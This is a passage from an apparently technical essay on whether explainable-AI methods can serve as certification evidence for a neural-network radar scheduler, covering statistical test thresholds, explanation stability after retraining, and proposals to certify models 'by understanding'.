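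A tester can show that a system fails any one of these lines. For example, if a line requires a 95 per cent success rate, a tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at least that high can allow no more than eight failures in 300 independent cases. The time limit is also a constraint. A message about the last two minutes covers 48 cycles, and 48 DL-LIME explanations take about 82 seconds, so the program could meet the limit only by explaining each cycle as it happened and keeping a running summary.

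The last line matters most for the operator's message because it provides the link to a safety outcome that AMLAS requires. A message that passes every other test but does not change what operators do should not count as safety evidence.

### Explanations after retraining

The monitor's proof remains valid when engineers retrain the network, because it holds whatever the network outputs. Trials and explanations of the old network do not automatically apply to the new one. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, under which an argument is valid only if valid evidence supports every claim. An explanation of the old network does not meet this standard unless somebody shows that it also describes the new one. The healthcare paper also requires engineers to regenerate explanations whenever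 they update a model.

The way a network is updated partly determines how much its explanations change. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) compares fine-tuning an existing network on new data with retraining from scratch. With one set of training settings, the parameters changed by an average of 1.53 after fine-tuning and 3.50 after retraining. Explanations were more stable for networks that were smoother or trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. A radar team could use these methods to limit the changes, but a stable explanation can be just as misleading as an unstable one.

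A change in a system's explanations after an update can be a useful warning. *Delta-Audit* (2025) describes a way to compare what an old and a new classifier rely on. Suppose a radar team applies the same idea to two schedulers that give nearly identical dwell times in every routine test. The old one adds 0.10 seconds to a look for every extra 1,000 square metres of tracking cost, and the new one apparently adds only 0.02. The new network may be relying on distance instead, which wouldn't affect dwell times noticeably until jamming raised the tracking cost of a nearby target. The team could confirm the change by raising only the tracking cost in the inputs to both networks, and the assessor could ask for jamming trials before accepting the update.

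Kapusta and colleagues treat retraining as a modification that a team must manage under an agreed procedure, and they require reassessment after major changes. A supplier could be tempted to favour explanations over new trials, because a computer can produce 300 explanations in minutes, while 3,000 ten-minute trials take 500 hours of radar time. An assessor should therefore agree before the first update which trials the supplier must repeat.

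### Whether explanation could become a route to certification

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that explanations could become a route to formal certification, and that authorities should move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They propose checking explanations against known physics, watching how explanations change under extreme conditions, and treating inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

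The best argument for using explanations in certification is that they can help show whether a model is likely to work in untested conditions. A model that relies on the right mechanism is more likely to work there than one that relies on a coincidence, but both may do well in trials. Some radar-image networks, for example, recognised vehicles partly by their backgrounds.

The proposal suits fluid mechanics, the field of Vinuesa and colleagues, better than it suits a scheduler. Conservation laws constrain correct predictions of airflow. The physics of radar determines how accurate a look of a given length will be, but not how accurately each target should be measured. A target 10 per cent farther away needs 46 per cent more time for an equally good measurement, yet it may be sensible for a network to give it less. Physics provides a few firm checks, such as the rotation test described earlier,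 but engineers can run those on the network directly.

Using inconsistency as a warning can also miss wrong explanations. The surrogate for the invented distance policy consistently produced the wrong reason, so it would have triggered no warning in any ordinary state.

Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation. An assessor can weigh the results of that validation like any other test results, which brings their position closer to that of people who would use explanations only to support other evidence. For now, there is stronger evidence for this supporting role, because Vinuesa and colleagues describe a possible framework, not a system that an authority has accepted on the basis of its explanations.

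A supplier could strengthen the case for giving explanations a larger role in certification by using them to predict where a new network will fail, before anyone tests it in unfamiliar conditions such as jamming. A second team would make predictions from the earlier trial results alone. If the predictions that used explanations were repeatedly better, an assessor would have grounds to give explanations weight in conditions that the trials had not covered.
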